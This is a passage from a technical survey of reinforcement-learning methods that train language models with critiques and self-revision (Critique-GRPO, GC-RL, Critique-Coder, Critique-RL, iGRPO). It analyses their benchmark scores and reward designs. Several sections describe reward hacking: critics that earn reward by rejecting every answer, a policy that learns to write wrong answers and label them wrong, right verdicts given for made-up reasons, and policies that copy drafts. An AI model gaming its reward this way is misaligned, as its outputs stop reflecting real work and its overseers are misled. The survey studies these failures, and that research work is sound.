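The detailed scores are a reason for caution about both runs. Self-critique with the key matched GRPO on Minerva-Math, at 52.6%, and led by 0.6 points on OlympiadBench and 0.03 on MMLU-Pro. Most of its advantage comes from correctly answering five more AMC questions, three more AIME questions and 15 more of the 198 science questions in GPQA-Diamond. It is odd that a method trained on mathematics gained so little on two of the larger mathematical benchmarks and so much on a science test.

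The evidence that the key helps is just as weak. The key adds 2.04 points to the average of all eight benchmarks, but 87% of that gain comes from three AMC questions and two AIME questions. On the other six benchmarks, the average difference is 0.35 points. The key could matter a great deal in training, but these scores are not enough to establish that.

In another run, a weaker model wrote the refinements, using the short critique that gives the verdict and the answer, and Qwen3-8B trained on them. Qwen3-8B averaged 65.55, against 68.13 for self-critique with the key. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the weaker model's refinements were worse and less like what Qwen3-8B would write. The kind of critique also changed, so the run doesn't isolate the value of having the policy revise its own work.

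### The 16.7-point gain on AIME 2024

Zhang and colleagues highlight AIME 2024, where self-critique with the answer key beat GRPO by up to 16.7 points. That number comes from a plot of pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. At $k = 1$, each question gets only one sampled answer, so chance has a large effect.

The gain in the same comparison is smaller when measured in other ways. It is 10 points in the table of greedy answers (60% versus 50%) and about 7 points when averaged over 32 sampled answers per question. On a test of 30 questions, these gains amount to three questions and about two, compared with five for the larger gain.

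The average over 32 samples is the best of the three estimates because it removes most of the luck in sampling, though not the luck in which 30 questions the competition contained. Zhang and colleagues consider all differences significant at $p < 0.01$, but the greedy scores on AIME alone are not enough to support that. If self-critique solved three questions that GRPO missed and GRPO solved none that self-critique missed, a two-sided sign test would give $p = 0.25$. Five such questions would give 0.06, and it takes eight to get below 0.01.

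More encouragingly, the plot shows self-critique ahead of GRPO from $k = 1$ to $k = 256$. With 256 attempts, a model has many chances to find an unlikely solution, so a lead at $k = 256$ suggests that training did more than make the model's usual answers more consistent.

### How much the critiques contribute

An ablation adds the components of Critique-GRPO one at a time to measure how much each contributes to the 5.9-point difference between GRPO and Critique-GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B.

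| Change | Points added to the average |
|---|---|
| Removing the penalty for drift from the starting model | 1.5 |
| Adding refinements guided by language feedback | 0.6 |
| Selecting correct refinements first | 0.7 |
| Policy shaping | 3.1 |

The first gain does not come from critiques. That row has the same scores as Dr. GRPO, so the change may include removing the divisions as well as the penalty. Feedback and selection together add 1.3 points, and shaping, which reweights unlikely tokens, adds more than twice that.

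The critiques may contribute more than 0.6 points, because shaping acts on the refinements and would have nothing to reweight without them. Yan and colleagues, who introduced the shaping function in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, found that it raised the average from 44.4 to 47.8 when the training group included outside solutions, but lowered it from 45.5 to 42.0 when the model trained only on its own direct responses. Without shaping, adding the outside solutions made the model slightly worse. Shaping and the solutions it acts on work together, so an ablation that adds shaping last attributes their whole joint effect to shaping.

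Changing only the text of the feedback is a better way to isolate the critique's effect. Zhang and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-7B.

| Feedback in the refinement prompt | Length in tokens | Average of all eight | Average without AIME and AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain GRPO) | – | 41.18 | 45.04 |
| Verdict | 7 | 44.62 | 48.11 |
| Verdict and right answer | 15 | 45.30 | 48.31 |
| Step-by-step critique | 683 | 47.08 | 49.03 |
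| Longer step-by-step critique | 2,079 | 46.00 | 48.13 |

The bare verdict contains no information beyond the reward, yet training with it produced 3.4 of the 5.9 points gained over GRPO. About 1.5 of those 3.4 points presumably come from the changes shared with Dr. GRPO, which would leave about 2 points for a second attempt with almost no critique. A full critique adds another 2.5 points. Without AIME and AMC, the full critique adds only 0.9 points, while the verdict still beats GRPO by 3.1.

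This is hard to reconcile with the diagnostic study, where step-by-step critiques rescued eight times as many questions as verdicts did. Many of the additional rescues may teach the policy little, because even with shaping, the update gives hardly any weight to tokens that only the critique made likely. A refinement written after a bare verdict is probably closer to a solution the policy could have found unaided. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the difference between the two kinds of training run is small enough that it could also be partly due to chance.

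Comparing the paper's first version, from 2025, with the 2026 version gives a rough idea of how much such averages can move. Critique-GRPO with the verdict and right answer brought Qwen2.5-7B to 43.45 in the first version and 45.30 in the second, while the score with the full critique fell from 48.07 to 47.08. These shifts are larger than the 0.6- and 0.7-point differences in the ablation, but they are not pure noise, because some details of the method changed between the versions.

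More detailed feedback did not keep improving the results. They were about one point worse with critiques of about 2,079 tokens than with critiques of 683. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model has trouble picking out the important parts of a long text. A simpler explanation may be the maximum prompt length, which their settings list as 1,024 tokens. A refinement prompt has to hold the question, the earlier solution and the critique, so the software would have cut the longer critiques short unless refinement prompts had a separate, higher limit.

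The entropy explosion and lower scores under inverted verdicts show that the policy responds to the content of a critique, so the gains don't come from just any extra text in the prompt. But a false verdict misleads the policy, for example into abandoning a correct solution. Replacing each critique with one written for a different question would be a gentler test of whether the specific comments matter.

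Higher entropy may also explain Critique-GRPO's results, with the critiques playing a smaller part. The policy's entropy fell almost to zero under GRPO and had reached a similar level by step 150 under Dr. GRPO. Critique-GRPO kept it higher, with several peaks before step 200. A policy with near-zero entropy gives nearly the same answer every time, so it stops discovering new solutions. Any reasonable source of unfamiliar correct solutions might prevent this, even without critiques.

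The experiments lack a control run in which plain GRPO would get fourteen attempts per question instead of eight, to match the number Critique-GRPO makes on a question that goes through the second phase. If the policy solves a question 5% of the time, the chance of at least one success rises from 34% with eight attempts to 51% with fourteen, even without critiques.

The control would therefore sample fourteen direct responses, keep seven, and fill the eighth place with a correct answer from the other seven, if there is one. It should run both with and without shaping, because shaping hurt on-policy training in Yan and colleagues' test. The gap between the better of those runs and the verdict-only run would measure the value of a second look at a failed answer, and the gap between the verdict-only run and 47.08 would measure the value of the critique. Matching the budget this way is practical,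 since Hatamizadeh, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2026), in *iGRPO*, compare their own two-phase method with GRPO at equal numbers of rollouts.

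## Training on the critiques themselves in GC-RL, Critique-Coder and Critique-RL

Critique-GRPO uses a critique to get a better answer and then leaves the critique out of the update. GC-RL, Critique-Coder and Critique-RL train a model on the critiques it writes. Once the checker has scored an answer, the model reads the question and that answer, writes a critique that ends in a verdict, and earns a reward if the verdict agrees with the checker. This requires no new questions, and researchers hope that a model that learns to find mistakes will also make fewer of them. As in Critique-GRPO, though, the checker can test only the verdict, not the reasons.

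### Drawing answers from a store

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, call their method GC-RL, for generation and critique reinforcement learning. In each step, the policy writes five answers to each question in a new batch, as in ordinary GRPO. It also writes five critiques of each question-answer pair taken from a store filled by earlier steps. One update then trains on both the new answers and the critiques. The policy doesn't have to finish the new answers before writing critiques, because it critiques stored ones.

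A filter discards the five answers to a question if they are all right or all wrong. Otherwise, it picks one right and one wrong answer at random and stores both. GC-RL therefore doesn't directly help with questions where all five answers are wrong, the case that Critique-GRPO was built for. It can help with those questions only by improving the policy in general.

The reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0.7 for a correct verdict, and 0 for a wrong answer or verdict. The lower reward for verdicts seems intended to make answers count for more, but whether it does depends on how the trainer forms its groups. Suppose five critiques of the same answer form their own group, and three of the verdicts are right. If the trainer divides by the group's standard deviation, the advantages are +0.82 for the right verdicts and −1.22 for the wrong ones, whether the reward for a right verdict is 0.7, 1 or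 100, because the division cancels the scale.

Yang and colleagues write that they mix answers and critiques into the same group before computing advantages. In that case the 0.7 reward for a correct verdict does matter, because with a shared average of 0.5, a correct answer is 0.5 above the average and a correct verdict only 0.2. But the baseline then averages over two different tasks, so it no longer adjusts cleanly for the difficulty of one question. Another of their experiments fits this reading. When they set the reward to 0.8 for correctly rejecting an answer and 0.6 for correctly accepting one, the policy accepted fewer answers, and its acceptances were more often right. If the groups had been separate and advantages had been divided by each group's standard deviation, that change would have had no effect.

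### Why the store needs a filter

Without a filter, critiques would far outnumber answers. If the policy writes $n$ answers to a question and $n$ critiques of each, it produces $n^2$ critiques, or 25 when $n = 5$. The filter keeps at most two answers per question, and often none, which limits the critiques to ten. Early in training, about 10% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers were right. At that rate, at most 41% of groups of five contain both right and wrong answers, so the store gains fewer than one answer per question on average.

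The low success rate causes a second problem, because most of the answers to be criticised would be wrong. Let $\rho$ be the share of right answers among those the policy criticises, $P_1$ the probability that it recognises a right answer, and $P_2$ the probability that it recognises a wrong one. The expected reward for a critique is

$$0.7\,\big[\rho P_1 + (1-\rho) P_2\big].$$

With $\rho = 0.1$, a policy that calls every answer wrong has $P_1 = 0$ and $P_2 = 1$, and it earns 0.63 of a possible 0.7 without evaluating the answers. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the same policy earns 0.35. Yang and colleagues report that $\rho$ rose to about 0.45 late in training, so the incentive to call every answer wrong weakened but never reversed.

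They tested two corrections on Qwen2.5-7B, the filter and a reweighted reward. The second keeps a random sample of answers but gives a reward of $0.35/\rho$ for recognising a right answer and $0.35/(1-\rho)$ for recognising a wrong one. At $\rho = 0.1$, these rewards are 3.5 and 0.39, and the expected reward becomes $0.35(P_1 + P_2)$, the same as on balanced data.

| Answers that the policy criticises | Average answer accuracy | Average critique accuracy |
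|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 57.3 | 74.9 |
| Random sample with reweighted rewards | 58.0 | 77.4 |
| One right and one wrong from each mixed group | 59.3 | 78.6 |

Ordinary training on answers alone reached 56.7, so most of GC-RL's advantage disappears without some form of balancing.

### What the added critiques are worth

Yang and colleagues trained five small models on 16,000 mathematics questions and tested them on five benchmarks.

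| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Critiques only | Answers only | Both (GC-RL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6 | 48.3 | 56.7 | 59.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 13.3 | 21.7 | 40.4 | 43.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7.1 | 13.3 | 31.7 | 33.9 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 14.3 | 20.1 | 37.9 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 38.3 | 43.4 | 53.8 | 56.0 |

The gain over answer training is between 2.2 and 2.8 points on every model, and this consistency is more convincing than any single result. On Qwen2.5-7B, almost half of the gain comes from OlympiadBench, where accuracy rose from 33.7% to 39.8%.

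Critique accuracy on the same model was 73.8% after training on critiques alone and 78.6% after joint training. The test set has equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so guessing would score 50%. The comparison omits the model trained only on answers, so it is hard to tell how much of the skill came from practice at critiquing and how much from being better at mathematics.

The models learned to critique partly from a stronger model. Before reinforcement learning, Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 write 1,885 critiques, kept the 1,339 with the right format and verdict, and fine-tuned the models on them. If all the runs began from this warm start, as the description implies, it can't explain the difference between GC-RL and the other columns.

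A bigger concern is that GC-RL uses more computation, because the model generates critiques in addition to the usual answers to the same questions. Yang and colleagues call the critiques a "free lunch" because they need no extra data, but acknowledge that the method converges more slowly and uses more computing resources to improve performance. As with Critique-GRPO, the experiments lack a control that uses the extra computation to generate more answers per question. The 2.6-point gain on Qwen2.5-7B therefore shows that critiques get more out of a fixed set of questions, but not whether they beat ordinary training with the same amount of computation.

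In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for 1,000 steps either on answers or on verdicts about its own answers. Verdict training alone averaged 38.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, against 38.9% for answer training, and produced a model that used about a quarter as many tokens per problem. In GC-RL, by contrast, training on critiques alone finished more than eight points behind. This may be because Chen and colleagues began with instruction-tuned models, while Yang and colleagues used base models for their Qwen runs, and base models had more to learn about producing an answer at all.

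Here too, a step of verdict training requires more generation than a step of answer training. The policy first writes 1,024 answers, from which the software selects 128 to build a batch of verdict exercises, and then the policy writes 1,024 verdicts. A step of answer training generates only the 1,024 answers.

Chen and colleagues also found that the way of combining the two tasks matters. Mixing answers and verdicts in each update scored 37.2%, below answer training alone, while alternating between periods of answer and verdict training scored 40.3%. This seems to be only weak evidence against GC-RL's mixed updates, because the ranking depends on three small competitions, AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. On the other three benchmarks, mixing and alternating score about the same, averaging 46.2% and 46.0%, and both beat answer training alone, which averages 44.7%.

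Their study also fills the gap in GC-RL's critique scores. On solutions written by another model, answer training raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's verdict accuracy from 64.5% to 68.8%, close to the 69.5% reached with verdict training. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy stayed at 46% after answer training but rose to 62% after verdict training. A larger model may therefore learn much of the skill of judging solutions just by learning to solve problems.

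### Critiques in place of answers

Adding critiques to the usual training load makes a fair comparison difficult. *Critique-Coder* (Ruan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) avoids part of this problem by converting 20% of a set of 23,069 programming questions into critique exercises and leaving the rest as ordinary coding tasks. The policy generates eight responses per item in either case, so the number of rollouts stays the same.

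Before training began, Qwen3-Coder-30B wrote the programs that the models under training criticise, so this is not strictly self-critique. It solved 32% of the questions at the first attempt, compared with 44% for Qwen3-4B, the smaller of the two models under training, so the programs didn't come from a stronger teacher. Unlike GC-RL's exercises, they also don't reflect the policy's own changing mistakes.

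A correct verdict earns a reward of 1, reduced to 0.8 in the first part of training, and a program earns the share of tests it passes. Because some tests time out and make good programs fail, Ruan and colleagues label a program correct if it passes more than 80% of its tests. With 30 tests, a program can fail five and still count as correct. If a bug caused those failures, a policy that finds it and rejects the program gets 0.

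| Model | Before training | Coding tasks only | 20% critique exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 44.8 | 45.7 | 47.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.0 | 49.8 | 51.5 |

These are averages over five coding scores, including LiveCodeBench, which was also used to choose the best checkpoint. Without LiveCodeBench, the critique exercises add 1.2 points on the 4B model and 1.9 on the 8B model. Because the exercises replace coding tasks instead of adding to them, this is better evidence than GC-RL's that critiques are worth including in the update. On four non-programming logic tasks, the 4B model scored 52.8% after training with critique exercises, against 48.8% after training on coding tasks only.

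The benefit depends on keeping the share of critiques small. The 4B model averaged 46.2 with half the data converted to critiques, but 44.5 with all of it converted, slightly worse than before training. Ruan and colleagues suspect that a model trained too much on judging becomes less inclined to write full solutions.

Using the trained model's critiques to select among its own programs brought no improvement. Ruan and colleagues had the model write ten candidates for each problem and 64 critiques of each, then selected the candidate with the most favourable verdicts. They conclude that the exercises improve the model's reasoning before it answers, but that it is still poor at judging finished work.

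### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

GC-RL and Critique-Coder both reward a model for correctly judging whether an answer is right or wrong, which it can do by luck. A critique that rejects a wrong answer because of an imaginary error gets the same reward as one that finds the real error. A model is much less likely to reach the correct answer to a mathematics problem through faulty steps, because there are many possible answers.

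*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) measured this difference. Models often correctly chose which of two responses people preferred but gave a critique that didn't match the human one. The rate was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter judge. Such mismatches were extremely rare when models solved mathematics problems. Judging a mathematical solution lies between these tasks, because there are only two possible verdicts but the judge can often find the right one by solving the problem.

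A noisy reward can still favour careful checking. If each right verdict receives a reward of 0.7, and careful checking is right 90% of the time while guessing is right 50% of the time, their average rewards are 0.63 and 0.35, so training favours checking. But if a superficial cue, such as the length of the answer, gives the right verdict 80% of the time, relying on it yields an average reward of 0.56 with far less work, and training gives the model only a weak incentive to check properly.

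Yang and colleagues observed a severe case when they trained only on critiques of answers drawn from the changing policy, which came to produce wrong answers and label them all wrong. Critique training on a fixed set of answers worked much better. The update in the failed run covered only critiques, so no reward directly reinforced a wrong answer. Yang and colleagues describe the wrong answers as deliberate, but a feedback loop is enough to explain them. As the answers get worse, "wrong" becomes the safer verdict, and a policy trained only to reject answers may get worse at producing them.

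Chen and colleagues also trained on live answers without rewarding the answers, and their models improved. They put equal numbers of right and wrong answers in every batch, so a model that rejected everything would have earned only half the reward. The trouble in GC-RL's critique-only run therefore probably came more from an imbalance between right and wrong answers than from using live answers. Joint training gives further protection because it also rewards correct answers.

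To make the reward depend on the reasons, Yang and colleagues also test whether a critique leads to a correct refinement. They sample $n$ refinements, count the $k$ that are correct, and add $0.7k/n$ to the reward if the verdict was "wrong" or $0.1k/n$ if it was "correct". Averaging over many refinements would reduce the noise, but to limit the cost they used $n = 1$. Each critique then has one of these total rewards:

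| First answer | Verdict | Reward if the refinement is right | Reward if the refinement is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | "Wrong" | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Wrong | "Correct" | 0.1 | 0 |
| Right | "Correct" | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Right | "Wrong" | 0.7 | 0 |

On a wrong answer, a useful critique now earns twice as much as a useless one with the same verdict. The rule is less sensible on a right answer, where a false alarm lowers the reward by only 0.1 if the refinement stays right anyway. If refinements always preserved right answers and never corrected wrong ones, the policy would maximise its reward by calling an answer wrong unless it was at least 87.5% confident that the answer was right. The repair therefore brings back some of the bias that the filter removed.

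Training on critiques still raised both answer accuracy and critique accuracy on MATH-500, with and without joint training. Yang and colleagues also use the combined reward as a test score for critiques. For Qwen2.5-7B, this score averages 0.83 after training on critiques alone and 0.88 after joint training. About two-thirds of that rise comes from a higher share of correct verdicts. The rest could reflect better reasons in the critiques, or just the jointly trained policy's greater skill at writing a second answer.

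### Paying for a better second answer

*Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) bases the reward mainly on the revised answer. It uses an actor and a critic with the same base model. The actor answers the question, the critic comments, and the actor revises its answer. Supervised training first teaches the actor to follow critiques, and the actor then stays fixed. Reinforcement learning updates only the critic, so any improvement in the final answer must come from the critiques.

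Preliminary experiments on grade-school word problems compared three rewards based on the actor's two answers. The first reward is 1 if the second answer is right. The second is the second answer's score minus the first answer's score. The third gives 1 for correcting a wrong answer and 0.2 for keeping a right answer right.

With the first two rewards, the critic became too cautious, protecting right answers but doing little to correct wrong ones. Their similar results make sense because a critic cannot change the first answer, so subtracting that answer's score shifts the reward of every critique of it by the same amount. On average, this leaves the direction of learning unchanged. With the third reward, the critic prompted more successful corrections but also led the actor to abandon right answers.

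A short calculation shows why. Let $q$ be the probability that the first answer is right, $f$ the chance that a revision fixes a wrong answer, and $d$ the chance that it spoils a right one. If the actor otherwise keeps its answer, recommending a revision changes the expected reward by

$$(1-q)f - qd \quad\text{under the first two rewards, and}\quad (1-q)f - 0.2\,qd \quad\text{under the third.}$$

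When $f = d$, the first two rewards favour revision only if the answer is probably wrong ($q < 0.5$). The third favours it up to $q = 0.83$, so the critic can gain reward by challenging answers that are probably right. If the actor spoils right answers more easily than it fixes wrong ones, the threshold for the first two falls below 0.5, and the critic does best by approving some answers that are probably wrong. None of the three directly rewards an accurate verdict. Xi and colleagues found that the critic got better at recognising either right answers or wrong ones, but worse at recognising the other kind.

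Critique-RL trains the critic's verdict first. In stage I, the critic gets a reward of 1 if its verdict agrees with the checker, and the actor doesn't revise its answer. Stage II rewards the critic when the actor's second answer is correct, adds a smaller reward for a correct verdict, and penalizes the critic for drifting from its stage I version. Each stage lasts 500 steps.

| Critic for Qwen2.5-7B | MATH | GSM8K | AQuA | Verdict accuracy on MATH |
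|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, first answer only | 45.74 | 75.66 | 63.39 | – |
| Supervised training only | 51.84 | 78.77 | 59.45 | 67.59 |
| CTRL, rewarded through the second answer | 53.86 | 81.35 | 64.96 | 71.42 |
| Critique-RL | 58.40 | 87.72 | 65.75 | 85.20 |

Critique-RL beats CTRL, an earlier method without a verdict reward, by a large margin on the first two benchmarks and by less than one point on AQuA. In the 2026 version of *Critique-RL*, the score on MATH rises from 58.4% to 63.1% when the software marks the wrong answers for the critic, so bad verdicts still lower the score by nearly five points.

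The importance of the separate first stage is less clear. On the 3-billion-parameter model, skipping stage I lowers the MATH score from 48.6% to 47.6%. Keeping stage I but dropping the verdict reward and the drift penalty from stage II lowers it to 47.3%, and skipping stage II lowers it to 45.9%. The critic evidently needs a reward for accurate verdicts, but most of the benefit remains when that reward is combined with the reward for second answers in a single stage.

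Critique-RL also writes three texts per question at test time, so a single answer is a weak comparison. Xi and colleagues therefore also tested an actor trained directly on its answers, with and without majority voting. It scored 49.78% on MATH with one answer, 52.39% with a majority vote over three answers and 56.75% with a vote over twelve, all below Critique-RL's 58.40%. SCoRe, which trains one model to correct itself, scored 56.52%.

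However, the directly trained actor seems to be a weak baseline. It gained only four points from its starting 45.74%. In Yang and colleagues' experiments on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of that benchmark, ordinary answer training raised the same base model from 55.6% to 75.4%. The training data and starting checkpoints differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but a gap this wide makes it doubtful that training a critic is more worthwhile than training the actor well.

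The benefit also shrinks with a reasoning model as the actor. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the critic raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 84.6% to 86.6%, while a critic with only supervised training raised it to 85.6%. On TheoremQA, accuracy rose from 21.6% on first answers to 29.8% on second answers written after the supervised critic's critique, though only 24% of that critic's verdicts were right. Critique-RL raised verdict accuracy to 51%, but second answers improved by only another 0.6 points. Much of the gain on this benchmark must come from something other than accurate judgement, perhaps from the chance to try again.

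### Checking the reasons

A successful refinement is therefore imperfect evidence that the critique before it was good. Xi and colleagues had GPT-4o examine 600 critiques after which the actor corrected a wrong answer. GPT-4o judged that 96.2% of the critiques gave the right verdict and that 93.3% were high quality. This suggests that critiques rewarded for a correction are usually sound, but the sample excludes failed corrections and answers that were right from the start.

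*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) credits a critique only if it identifies a real weakness, the actor follows it, and the revision improves that particular aspect. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) keeps a critique only if the refined answer is correct and the critique also passes a separate check for relevance and usefulness.

Another approach is to grade the reasons directly. The verifier in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) scores mathematical proofs, and it could receive full reward for a correct score even if it cited faults that did not exist. The developers trained a second model to check whether the cited faults exist and justify the score, and added its feedback to the verifier's training. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) rewards a judging model only when both its verdict and its rationale are right. Training on verdicts alone had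 made the rationales worse. With the stricter reward, the rationales' agreement with the reference rationales rose from 25% to 37%.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, apply a similar idea to the self-checking inside a single answer. GPT-4o reads the whole solution and scores its reflections from 0 to 10, with a maximum of 2 if the model rejects a correct step or confirms a wrong one. It gives higher scores to reflections that locate the error, correct it or verify the result by another method. On AIME 2024, a 1.5-billion-parameter model stalled at 42–44% with either this reward or the outcome reward alone, and peaked near 49% with both. A 7-billion-parameter model rose from an average of 58.5% to 61.7% after fine-tuning on its own filtered critiques, and to 65.1% after reinforcement learning. The larger model had no run with the outcome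 reward alone, so the last 3.4 points can't be attributed to the reflection scores. The grading prompt also contains no answer key, so GPT-4o has to work out whether each reflection is right.

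## Revising the best sampled answer without a critique in iGRPO

iGRPO, which Hatamizadeh and colleagues at NVIDIA published in February 2026, avoids rewarding bad critiques by not using any. The policy writes several drafts, the software adds the best one to the prompt, and the policy answers the question again, with the choice of draft as its only feedback.

### From drafts to an update

For each question $q$, the policy samples $N$ drafts and the checker scores them. iGRPO appends the highest-scoring draft $\hat d$ to the question, and the policy samples $G$ refinements from this longer prompt. GRPO then compares the refinements with each other and updates the policy only on the refinements. In the main runs, $N$ and $G$ are both 4, for a total of eight completions per question.

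The draft stays in the prompt during the update, so training adjusts $\pi(y' \mid q, \hat d)$. Because the sampling and training prompts match, the clipping rule works as designed and iGRPO needs no shaping function. Critique-GRPO instead trains on its refinements with only the question in the prompt. The drawback of iGRPO is that it never updates the policy on the question alone, although the policy receives only the question at test time.

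If the policy solves a question with probability $p$, the chosen draft is correct whenever at least one of the $N$ drafts is:

$$P(\hat d \text{ correct}) = 1-(1-p)^N$$

With $p = 0.2$ and $N = 4$, the probability that at least one draft is correct is $1 - 0.8^4 \approx 0.59$. As training raises $p$, the drafts improve too, which Hatamizadeh and colleagues call a bootstrapping effect. But the policy doesn't necessarily learn more from a better draft, since a correct one leaves little to improve.

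### What the policy can learn from a correct draft

A refinement that rewords a correct draft gets the same reward as one that solves the problem again. Hatamizadeh and colleagues write that the model learns to refine the draft rather than merely copy it, but they don't measure how much the refinements overlap with the drafts. The only safeguard in the appendix is the prompt instruction "Do not repeat the draft verbatim." The prompt also instructs the policy to treat the draft as guidance and fix its mistakes, but doesn't indicate whether the draft was graded correct.

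At $p = 0.2$, a refinement that repeats the draft's final answer succeeds 59% of the time, compared with 20% for one that ignores the draft. While a group contains both kinds, the update will on average favour the refinements that copy the answer. Once all four refinements copy it, they get the same reward and the advantages are zero, so the policy learns nothing more from the question.

In *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts*, Deng (2026) trained Mathstral-7B with a smaller model's correct solution to the same problem in its prompt, then tested it without one. Its accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 57.2% and then fell to about 36%, compared with 70.8% after training without drafts. Its answers had shrunk to near-copies of the drafts. Deng had warned the model in the prompt that the draft might contain errors and told it to "Write your own correct solution", so the kind of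 instruction iGRPO relies on wasn't enough to prevent copying.

In *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization*, Phan, Hegde and colleagues (2026) saw the same shortcut when they kept a full reference solution in the prompt. The model soon began answering in a few tokens and earned high rewards, but it did poorly without the solution. In a simulation, accuracy on hard problems fell to chance.

iGRPO is less exposed than either of these set-ups, because some of its drafts are wrong and blind copying then earns nothing. How much protection this gives depends on how often the drafts are wrong. Most of the runs trained on MATH, a set of 7,500 competition problems, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B already solved 92.8% of the related MATH-500 test before training. The best of four drafts must then be right on most questions, although the limit of 4,096 tokens during training, against 65,000 at test time,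 probably made more drafts fail.

Some indirect evidence suggests that iGRPO didn't collapse into copying. Its test scores rose, and its responses stayed nearly as long as GRPO's, whereas the copying policies in the other two studies wrote much shorter answers. But a verbatim copy would be as long as the original, so length alone can't rule out copying.

The prompt limit may have helped by accident. Hatamizadeh and colleagues give a maximum prompt length of 1,024 tokens, but a draft can run to 4,096. If the limit also applied to the second phase, the software must have shortened or dropped many drafts, and some would have lost their final answers. The paper doesn't explain how the long drafts fitted into the prompt.

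A correct draft often leads to a group of answers that are all correct, even if the policy doesn't copy it. *Learning from Repaired Reasoning* (2026) reports that a worked reference solution in the prompt raised a model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 71.7% to 99.2%. At that accuracy, all four answers in a group would be correct 97% of the time, giving them equal rewards and zero advantage. Some of the correct answers also took conclusions from the reference without deriving them. An unlabelled draft by the policy itself should have a similar but weaker effect.

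When a group does give a signal, what the model learns from it depends on whether the draft is right. If the draft and three of the four refinements are right, the wrong refinement gets a negative advantage three times the size of each positive one, so the update mainly discourages spoiling a correct draft. If the draft is wrong and only one refinement is right, that refinement gets the large advantage, which is positive.

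Models trained to revise can learn mainly to leave their answers alone. *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding* (2026) studied models that locate an object in an image and then adjust their prediction over several steps. After supervised training, the last prediction was 15.6 percentage points worse than a single attempt. GRPO cut the gap to 5.5 points, mostly by teaching the model to change its prediction less, and repeated attempts never beat a single one. iGRPO differs in that it uses revision only to train the model for single answers, but its reward gives the same incentive to leave a good answer alone.

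### When every draft is wrong

When all four drafts are wrong, the choice of the "best" one is arbitrary. The appendix also lists a reward for correct formatting, so the software may select a correctly formatted wrong answer, but formatting has no bearing on the mathematics. The policy gets less information than it would from Critique-GRPO's shortest critique, which states that the answer is incorrect.

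Critiques matter most when every draft in a group fails, because a critic can point to an error that no choice among the drafts would reveal. This is the main argument for using them. Zhang and colleagues found a high rescue rate for step-by-step critiques, but GPT-4o wrote those critiques with access to the answer, so the rate is closer to an upper limit than to what a model could achieve by critiquing itself.

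A wrong draft could still help by showing the policy an approach to avoid or repair. Phan and colleagues prove that, for an equal number of attempts, guidance raises the chance of finding a correct answer only if a guided attempt succeeds more often than an unguided one. Checking this condition for iGRPO requires the success rate after a wrong draft, which Hatamizadeh and colleagues don't report. Deng's experiments suggest that wrong drafts may not help. Training with wrong drafts of the same problem gave 70.4% on MATH-500, about the same as the 70.8% without drafts. Deng thinks the policy stayed close to the wrong draft and made only small edits.

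iGRPO also has fewer answers from which to learn. GRPO compares all eight completions, while iGRPO compares only the four refinements, and a correct draft from the first phase gets no direct reinforcement. The table below shows how often each method would get a group with both right and wrong answers. It assumes that a correct draft raises the success rate to 90% and that a wrong draft leaves it at $p$. Both assumptions are only illustrative.

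| Success rate $p$ from the question alone | Chosen draft is correct | Mixed group in GRPO (8 answers) | Mixed group in iGRPO (4 refinements) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4% | 8% | 5% |
| 0.05 | 19% | 34% | 21% |
| 0.2 | 59% | 83% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 99% | 38% |
| 0.8 | >99% | 83% | 34% |

Under these assumptions, iGRPO gets a signal less often than GRPO at every level of difficulty. It would match GRPO at $p = 0.05$ only if seeing a wrong draft roughly doubled the success rate, to about 10%. If iGRPO trains better models anyway, its groups must be more instructive than GRPO's, or the draft must help in a way not included in this calculation.

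A small ablation supports the concern about group size. iGRPO scored 67.79 with four completions in total (presumably two drafts and two refinements), 69.87 with eight, 70.17 with sixteen and 70.33 with thirty-two. The model appears to be DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, because the score for eight completions matches that model's main result. The untrained model's six scores average 67.82, so training with four completions produced no measurable gain.

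### The comparison at eight completions

Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained every method with eight completions per question and gave the models only the question at test time. The scores below are averages over six mathematics benchmarks: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, MATH-500, AMC 2023, Minerva-Math and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The Self-Verification method trains the policy to check answers as well as write them.

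| Starting model | Untrained | GRPO | Self-Verification | Critique-GRPO | iGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-H-8B | 29.65 | 41.08 | 42.86 | 43.39 | 45.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 67.82 | 68.29 | 69.08 | 69.14 | 69.87 |
| OpenMath-Nemotron-7B | 74.83 | 75.02 | – | – | 76.07 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 70.47 | 71.29 | – | – | 73.02 |
| OpenMath-Nemotron-14B | 75.41 | 76.73 | – | – | 78.00 |

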